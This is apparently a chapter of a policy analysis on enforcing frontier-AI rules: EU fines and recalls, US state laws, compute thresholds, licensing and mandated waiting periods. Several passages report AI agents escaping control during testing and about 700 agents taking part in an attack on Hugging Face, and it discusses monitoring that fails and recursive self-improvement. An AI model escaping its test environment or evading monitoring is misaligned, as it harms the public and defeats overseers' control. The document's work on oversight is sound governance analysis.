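If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This partly answers the complaint that regulators are too slow. But the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any rule. Lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents.

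Fines are much slower. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to answer, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. Since leading AI models now stay ahead for only weeks, a fine that slow would come too late to control the model that prompted it and could only discourage the company from doing the same with a later one. The Commission can still punish old conduct, because it has five years to impose a fine and each information request restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

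Binding commitments may prove the most useful of the middle responses. The developer proposes its own safeguards, so officials don't have to design them, and the Commission can make them compulsory without first proving an infringement. But a developer may offer only what it already planned to do. Officials can reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments, if it gave them misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. They will often need that last ground if developers keep improving their models.

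### Fines in the American states

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois also rely on their attorneys general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court has to decide each case, which can take years if the company contests it. California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53, and New York and Illinois can't use their penalties until their laws take effect at the start of 2027.

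The difference from the EU's maximum grows with the size of the developer. Treating a dollar and a euro as equal:

| Developer's yearly turnover | EU maximum fine | A $1 million state fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 15 million | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 300 million | 0.01% |
| 300 billion | 9 billion | 0.0003% |

The bottom row roughly corresponds to Alphabet. A company that commits a hundred violations could face state fines of up to $100 million in California and $298 million in New York or Illinois, so the total may depend on whether a court treats a year of missing reports as one violation or several.

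### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed enforced self-regulation, also proposed arranging a regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator starts near the bottom with most firms, moves up when a firm does not comply, and moves back down when it does. The pyramid narrows because the regulator should need the harsher responses less often. Persuasion works partly because the firm knows the regulator can escalate.

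Six layers of enforcement amount to at most 2.6 bits of variety, and they differ mainly in severity. This helps a regulator treat a careless firm differently from a defiant one, but it doesn't help the regulator treat a model that leaks biological secrets differently from one that escapes its test environment. To do that, the regulator needs a choice of orders within each layer, such as blocking a topic or isolating a computer network.

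A gap in the middle of the pyramid weakens the layers above and below it. Suppose a breach would earn a developer €200 million and do the public €500 million of damage. The regulator can only fine the developer €1 million or ban the model, which would cost the developer €10 billion and the public €5 billion in lost use. The fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain. The ban would, if the developer thought there was more than a 2 percent chance of one. But a ban would do the public ten times as much damage as the breach, so the developer knows the regulator won't impose it. The fine then fails even as a warning, because the developer expects nothing worse to follow.

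A fine of €600 million would give officials another option. They could realistically use it because it would do the public very little harm, and it would deter the developer if the chance of being fined were above one third. The threat of a ban would also become more believable, since officials would need a ban only for a developer that had already ignored a large fine.

The EU has most of these intermediate responses on paper, because a fine can be any amount up to the maximum and officials can attach many different conditions to a model. It has yet to show that it will use them. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.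 Such a statement is easy to make, but developers will take it less seriously each time an incident passes and the Commission takes none of the steps short of a recall.

Climbing the pyramid one layer at a time also assumes that the regulator will get several chances. That is reasonable for late paperwork, but not for a developer that is about to publish the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, because the first breach can't be undone. In such cases the regulator has to be willing to start near the top, as the EU's interim measures allow.

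### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and 47 days after serving the company with a subpoena. Bonta alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit has two legal bases, neither of which was written for AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

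Much of the case concerns what OpenAI disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

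The state wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it improperly obtained and surrender profits from the violations, and it wants each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing to pay $2,500 per violation. These penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The court orders may matter more than either figure because a judge could require specific safeguards for dangerous tests, a middle response that SB 53's fines don't provide.

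OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman who says the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with the attorney general. Other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but the objection points to a weakness of regulating by lawsuit. An order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep testing models the same way until they were sued too.

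General law has a major advantage over a specialised statute because legislators don't have to foresee the danger. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, yet the state could still sue over it. But a developer can tell little in advance from terms like "unfair" and "nuisance" about how well it must isolate a test, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI may have to decide.

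Several states are using such laws at once. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harms from ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in that suit, including negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to Boone, at least eight states are already suing over the chatbot. These suits add enforcers without new legislation, but the states' courts could order different and even incompatible changes to the same product.

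### The government as a customer

Governments can also pressure developers through what they buy, which Hood would class as treasure used as an effector. The Pentagon did this when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

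Two federal courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August 2026 a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

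The designation gave the government a strong response without an AI statute. But every developer can influence its own models, so the argument that won on appeal does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones. In terms of Ashby's law, a sanction chosen on that basis carries almost no information about the disturbance. The government also imposed the designation on a company for insisting on limits that a safety regulator might well have wanted. Purchasing would work better as a safety tool if the government published a security standard in advance and stopped buying a particular product until it met the standard.

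### Reasons not to use a power

Most frontier developers the EU regulates are American, and the US government treats European action against American technology companies partly as a trade dispute. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. If a fine had a 10 percent chance of provoking tariffs that cost European exporters €20 billion, its expected cost would be €2 billion, more than the damage from many breaches. EU officials hope for a global agreement on AI and, according to Uuk's summary of the Financial Times, think Trump's losses in the November midterms have made one more likely. A fine would look less like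 a trade measure if the US government enforced similar rules.

Companies can also withhold products or investment. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Officials can rarely tell whether a company would carry out a threat to do this, because only the company knows its plans and it has an incentive to exaggerate. California has more to lose than the EU, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, but moving their researchers would be expensive for the companies too.

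Dependence on the products may be the hardest limit to overcome. A recall would hurt every European business that had built a service on the model, and officials need the models too. By 10 September, the day before Regnier spoke of recalls, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely, but advises companies to list the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and to rehearse switching to a second supplier or a model they host themselves. Governments could require the same of hospitals, banks and their own agencies. If users could switch more easily, a withdrawal would do the public less harm, and developers would have more reason to believe that officials would order one.

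## Compute and revenue thresholds

Every response a regulator makes takes staff time, so legislators also try to reduce the number of models and companies officials have to deal with. Laws on frontier AI mostly do this with thresholds. Their strictest duties apply only to developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computation and, in some places, only if the developer also has large revenue.

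A compute or revenue threshold reduces the number of cases that reach the regulator, but it doesn't make the models on either side of it safer. A developer above the threshold can still build the same dangerous model as before. The threshold therefore helps only if the cases it removes needed no response.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and the legal thresholds apply to this total. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) incorrectly describes the measure as operations per second, which is a measure of hardware speed.

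A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

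Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years for this, so developers use thousands of chips at once. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the rule counts only the parameters used.

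### The lines in law

| Law | Training compute | Further test for the strictest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | In force |
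| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Llama 3.1-405B's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one. The thresholds also have different legal effects. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of expecting to reach it, and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. Because of the presumption, officials don't have to prove what each model can do before the duties apply.

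The three states use the same compute and revenue tests. The texts from the California Legislature, the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly all count the compute used for fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run. They measure revenue over the previous calendar year and include affiliated companies.

An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models made by distillation, in which a new model learns from a larger one, but the final text has no distillation clause. Legislators also replaced a test of the developer's computing costs with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

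A revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, spends $2 billion training a model above the compute threshold and sells nothing. California and New York would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to report critical safety incidents but not write a safety framework. A federal bill from July 2026 uses a better measure, spending on AI, alongside revenue. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and sets two higher tiers. The first covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. The second raises those figures to $10 billion and $5 billion. The start-up has no revenue, so it would fall outside both.

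### How many models and companies

Epoch AI's most detailed public list ends with models from mid-2025, so the true totals are now higher:

| Line | Models counted by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least 324 | |
| 10²⁵ | 33, and 22 more that might be above it | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 with estimates that high | About 30 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030 |

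The 10²⁵ forecast comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The 10²⁶ forecast comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which gives a range of about 10 to 80 models for 2027. The Epoch AI forecast covers only notable models and doesn't count different versions of the same model separately.

The 33 models came from only 12 developers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the duties for systemic risk. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier firms in the United States alone at five to ten. Kwon and Casper note that California keeps no register of the developers its law covers. New York's register should eventually provide an official count.

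As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will gradually stop filtering out models. The EU AI Office's safety unit had 36 people in July 2026, about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. With 306 models, the same staff would have more than eight each.

### Two kinds of error

A threshold can miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one, because a small model can be as capable as a larger one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3-mini probably took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 came out. Coding ability is relevant to cyberattacks, so a threshold that covers o1 but not o3-mini makes little sense for that danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic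 risk in the future.

Epoch AI's list of models above the European threshold includes OpenAI's video generator Sora and Inflection-2, a 2023 language model that has long since fallen behind. Neither is an obvious priority for an understaffed regulator. The Commission has addressed one form of this overinclusion at a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land quotes its guidelines as saying that a model above that threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

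A low threshold can make a small regulator miss more dangerous models, so it isn't always the better choice, even though missing a dangerous model is usually worse than examining a harmless one. Suppose there are 300 models, six of them dangerous, and officials can examine 30 a year. If a high threshold covers 30 models, including four of the dangerous ones, officials can examine them all. If a lower threshold covers 150 models, including all six, and officials can't tell which to examine first, they might choose 30 at random and would then examine only 1.2 dangerous models on average. Lowering the threshold helps only if the regulator has another way to decide which models to examine.

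### Ability that does not come from training compute

Developers can make a model more capable in at least four ways that its training compute doesn't show, or shows only partly.

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. They include better model designs, training data and methods for adjusting the model's parameters. The reductions accumulate each year, so they do the most to make a fixed threshold obsolete.

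Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters, which took 10²⁶ operations to train, and uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text for training a new model with 20 billion parameters. Training the new model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter per token. If both count, the total is about 9.2 × 10²⁴, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The new model exceeds the threshold only if the large model's training counts too. A company that buys such text from another developer may not know how much computation went into it.

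Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 move computation from training to the moment when somebody asks a question, and they do better on many tasks when they have more time. Two customers can therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, with the same training compute, depending on how much computing they pay for.

Scaffolding is software that connects a model to tools, gives it a memory, or lets many copies of it share a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The attack on Hugging Face suggests they may not be, since about 700 agents took part and the training compute of a single model would not have indicated what they could do together. A company that builds scaffolding around another developer's model doesn't train anything, so it is not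 a frontier developer under the state laws.

### A fixed line after three years

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, before reasoning models, so the current rate may differ.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) in three years. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would then need only about 4.4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold. A developer could therefore stay below both thresholds while building a model as capable as one that had only just crossed the American threshold three years earlier.

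The mid-2025 counts give a rough idea of how many models this would let through. There were about ten times as many models above 10²³ operations as above 10²⁵, so the number of models grows roughly with the square root of the factor by which one lowers the line. Lowering it 23-fold would catch about 4.8 times as many models. If all of them used the latest methods, the original line would catch only about one in 4.8 of the models with the ability it was meant to mark. It would miss 79 percent:

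| Time to halve the computation needed | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ | Share of equally capable models below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 59% |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 79% |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ | 92% |

These shares are probably too high, because not every developer uses the latest methods. They also apply only to abilities that stay dangerous. The ability to help make a pathogen probably stays dangerous, but some abilities become less so as people adapt, for example by fixing the software flaws a model can find.

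A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should therefore fall over time. One meant to mark the most advanced models should rise with their training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models. A threshold set at 10²⁵ in late 2023 would have had to rise 125-fold in three years, to about 1.25 × 10²⁷, to keep pace with the frontier. To keep marking the same ability, it would have had to fall to about 4.4 × 10²³, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

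The EU has this problem now. Its legal definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would give the safety unit fewer models to oversee, but would also exempt models with all the capabilities that worried legislators in 2023.

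California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are good criteria, but the department can only recommend changes, which legislators would then have to pass. According to PolicyRisk, the July federal bill would let an official raise the thresholds by rule. A power only to raise them can exempt some harmless models, but it can't extend the law to dangerous models below the thresholds.

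### Triggers that follow the danger more closely

A law could apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. This capability threshold would address the danger directly, but somebody would have to test every model to know whether the law applied to it. If a test took two specialists three weeks, testing 306 models would take about 40 specialists a full year, which is more people than the whole safety unit had in July.

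Capability thresholds can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability triggers the law, developers have a reason not to look for it. Abilities are also hardest to judge during training, when some of the risks may already exist. WilmerHale reports that the Commission similarly thought it was not feasible to define general-purpose models by a precise list of capabilities, and so relied on compute and on the kinds of output a model can produce. Capability thresholds work better inside safety frameworks, where a developer already has to run the tests and the result determines which safeguards it needs.

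A regulator could instead make its own list of models to regulate. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer never reported it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the kinds of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss. A list can include a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold. But officials first have to know that the model exists, and then gather enough evidence to defend their choice if the developer challenges it. This takes a lot of work for each model, so a list is better for correcting a threshold's mistakes than for replacing the threshold.

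*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the Commission's research service, proposes another criterion, the number of people who interact directly with a model. This measure suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users even when the model is well behind the frontier. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study acknowledges that the criterion could bring more providers under the law and require regulators to learn how to monitor effects on society. Counting users would also be nearly useless for a dangerous model that only a company's own staff use.

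### Regulating the developer

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead of models. Their illustrative wording would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The rules could then apply to everything risky a covered company does, including how it tests internal models, screens new employees and protects its research secrets.

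Applying the law to companies rather than individual models would avoid several problems with counting operations. A developer's small models, distilled models and groups of agents would all be covered because the company is. Nobody would need to decide whether a failed training run counts towards the total, or whether a model that learns continuously from its users is still in training. These questions have several defensible answers, and if each state chose its own, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Developers could also exploit the differences to stay just under a threshold.

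The information is also easier to obtain, because companies already keep accounts and outside auditors check them. An official who can't estimate training compute may still be able to read a budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the firm because products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can endanger the rest.

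Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this trigger to need updating much less often than one based on models, but developers' spending changes quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion in compute spending would have missed Anthropic in 2023, and by now it may cover companies well behind the frontier. Accountants would also have to decide which costs count as research on advanced AI and which come from serving customers. The sample definition covers work aimed at "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing" typical human thought, and a company's lawyers could dispute at length which work qualifies.

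An entity trigger also misses a small group that downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards. A threshold based on the group's own training spending misses it too, because someone else paid to train the model.

### Why keep compute as the first filter

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. People often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release, which is too late if the model causes harm or someone steals it. Frontier training also needs large, visible data centres and scarce chips, so only a few companies can do it, and the cost of complying is small compared with the cost of training. According to PPC Land, the Commission chose compute partly because developers can estimate it easily.

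Advance warning is the best of these reasons, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) try to make more use of it in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission. They propose that a developer notify officials when it commits the resources for a training run. If the run takes four months, officials would then have at least that long to find a biologist or arrange secure access. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly.

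Belfield says the argument depends on compute continuing to drive progress and would weaken if algorithms improved a great deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is already happening. They note that training after the initial stage rose from about 1 percent of a model's training compute to between 10 and 20 percent by 2025, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with relatively little compute. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, criticises the AI Act's thresholds for departing from technology-neutral rules.

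Compute is also harder to check from outside than supporters of compute thresholds suggest. Epoch AI describes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When it estimates compute from a model's test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, or 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above it. A regulator therefore needs the developer's records, and perhaps the data centre's, to settle a close case.

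These objections are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but they are weaker reasons not to use it as the first of several filters. A law could require notification from any developer that plans a very large training run or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, so a developer below one threshold could still be covered by the other. Tests could then determine which of these developers need strict safeguards. The notification would need only a page or two, so it would mean little extra work for a developer whose model turned out to be harmless.

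### What the filter hides

A regulator with a threshold receives few reports about models below it, and may come to think that those models are safe. Beer warned that "the lethal variety attenuator is sheer ignorance". Ignorance reduces the number of problems officials deal with as effectively as any filter, but the problems continue. A regulator that judged its threshold only by the models it had examined would never discover what the threshold had missed.

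The danger is greatest for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't find their faults. If such a model also falls below the threshold, regulators may have neither a report nor a complaint to act on.

A regulator can check its filter by testing a few of the models it let through. If 5 percent of the models below the line were dangerous, testing 20 at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Models that anyone can download are the easiest to test first, because officials don't need the developer's permission. They are also worth testing because the best of them were only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability in October 2026, as Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports.

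## Licensing, supervision and required waiting periods

Licensing requires a developer to wait for officials' approval, whereas a developer above a compute threshold can proceed until someone objects. If officials are slow or can't understand the evidence, the model stays unused. In the earlier example of four models, halting every release kept the public safe but gave up the benefit of the harmless one. A licensing law begins with the same halt, which officials then lift for one model at a time.

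Delay therefore hurts the developer, which also bears the burden of proof. Under ordinary enforcement, a regulator usually has to show that a model is dangerous or that the developer broke a rule before it can stop the model. Under licensing, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, and unanswered questions count against the application. This gives the developer a strong reason to share evidence with an ill-informed regulator, but only evidence that helps its case.

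### How a licence would work

Belfield describes how a duty to notify officials of large training runs could grow into a licensing system, much as regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance. With some details filled in, the process might run like this:

1. The developer tells the regulator about a planned training run, including its size and location.
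2. It submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The case covers the abilities it expects, its protection of the weights and its plan for tests. Nuclear operators write similar documents.
3. Officials or independent assessors examine the case and ask questions.
4. The regulator refuses permission, grants it, or grants it on conditions, such as a cyber test halfway through the run.
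5. The developer reports any result that departs from its forecast, and officials can suspend the run.
6. Before release, the developer applies again with test results for the finished model. Officials can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.
7. After release, a major change to the model needs a new approval.

The process contains separate licences for training and for release. A government could also license the company itself:

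| Licence for | What officials can examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Forecasts, security and test plans | The model turns out more capable than forecast |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Thieves copy the model, or staff misuse it, before release |
| The company | Its managers, security and past conduct | A reputable company builds a dangerous model |

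A training licence comes early enough to prevent theft and internal misuse, but officials have to decide before anyone can test the model. A release licence is based on much better evidence. A company licence needs the fewest decisions, perhaps five every few years in a country with five frontier developers. But revoking it would shut down the whole business, so officials would hesitate to do it over one bad model.

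The current debate goes back to May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from academia, policy research and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper gave three reasons why regulators could not wait for harm before acting: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model already in use, and models can spread beyond anyone's control.

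Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and ways to make developers comply. These correspond closely to the standard, detector and effector of a control system. One option for enforcing compliance was to require a licence to release a model or, more ambitiously, to train one. They recognised that licensing could entrench large companies and reserved it for the riskiest activities.

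### Officials who stay in contact

A licensing decision is made at one moment, but frontier developers change their models and tools all year. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for supervision instead. Supervisors have powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. They stay in continuous contact with a few firms, as bank supervisors do.

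Suppose a supervisor learns that a developer plans to let a new model edit the company's own code next week, although the company's monitoring system has just failed a test. The supervisor can ask the company to repair the monitoring first, even if no legislator foresaw the situation. In Ashby's terms, contact with the company gives the supervisor better information, and discretion gives it more possible responses, including measures stronger than a letter but milder than a halt, which enforcers often lack.

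Discretion is also the main danger, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a supervisor who asks for nothing has judged well or grown too friendly with the firm. The article therefore recommends supervision only where no other approach would work, where the goal matters more than the risk of trusting officials with so much power, and where supervision could succeed. It argues that frontier AI meets these conditions.

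The success of supervision would depend heavily on staffing. Assigning a team of six to each of five developers would require 30 specialists, nearly as many as the EU AI Office's entire safety unit had in July 2026. Rotating the teams regularly would require more.

### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a combination of licensing and supervision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

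- Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model entered training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help build the next one.
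- Developers could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complies should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. The second condition matters for any licensing law because a mistaken approval would otherwise shield the developer from liability to the people it harmed.

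The waiting period is a direct attempt to slow the regulated system to its regulator's speed. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared AI to Tolkien's hurried hobbits and political institutions to a tree that takes a day to say hello. Lawmakers are hard to speed up, so the November outline would slow the models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

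Its target is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one sooner. Imagine that the next model takes 180 days to develop and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. The development times are 180 + 90 + 45 + … days, a sum that never exceeds 360, so on paper unlimited generations fit into a year. If each model must also wait w days before it helps with the next, n generations take 360 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + wn days:

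| Wait for each model | Generations completed in two years |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

In practice, development time can't shrink to zero, because experiments and training runs take time. But the calculation shows that a required wait sets a maximum speed, however good AI becomes at research. The wait also gives testers a known amount of time. Fourteen days is enough for little more than prepared tests, while 90 days might allow a study with human volunteers.

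Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and imagines runaway improvement taking six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That is a serious difference, but it would not guarantee that anyone solved the safety problems in time.

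A legally required waiting period would also need definitions that a company could not easily stretch. Under Anthropic's version, the new model can still work on safety and security, and some of that work also makes models more capable. A developer could also improve its models in steps that each fall short of "significantly more capable". Somebody inside the company would have to watch for both problems, and the embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates.

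American drug law uses both a waiting period and a licence. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency stops it. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval, however long that takes. Amodei's waiting period resembles the 30-day rule. If officials have nobody free to examine a model, the model starts work on its successor when the period ends. The wait is therefore much more useful if officials also have the power to block that work.

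### Support, and the charge of capture

Many of the companies' own employees wanted the means to slow down before Amodei's essays appeared. On 28 July 2026 they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei also signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

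Amodei did ask for one in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed within hours, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction. On 30 November, the day Amodei's outline came out, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed something close to a licence. Companies would share limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

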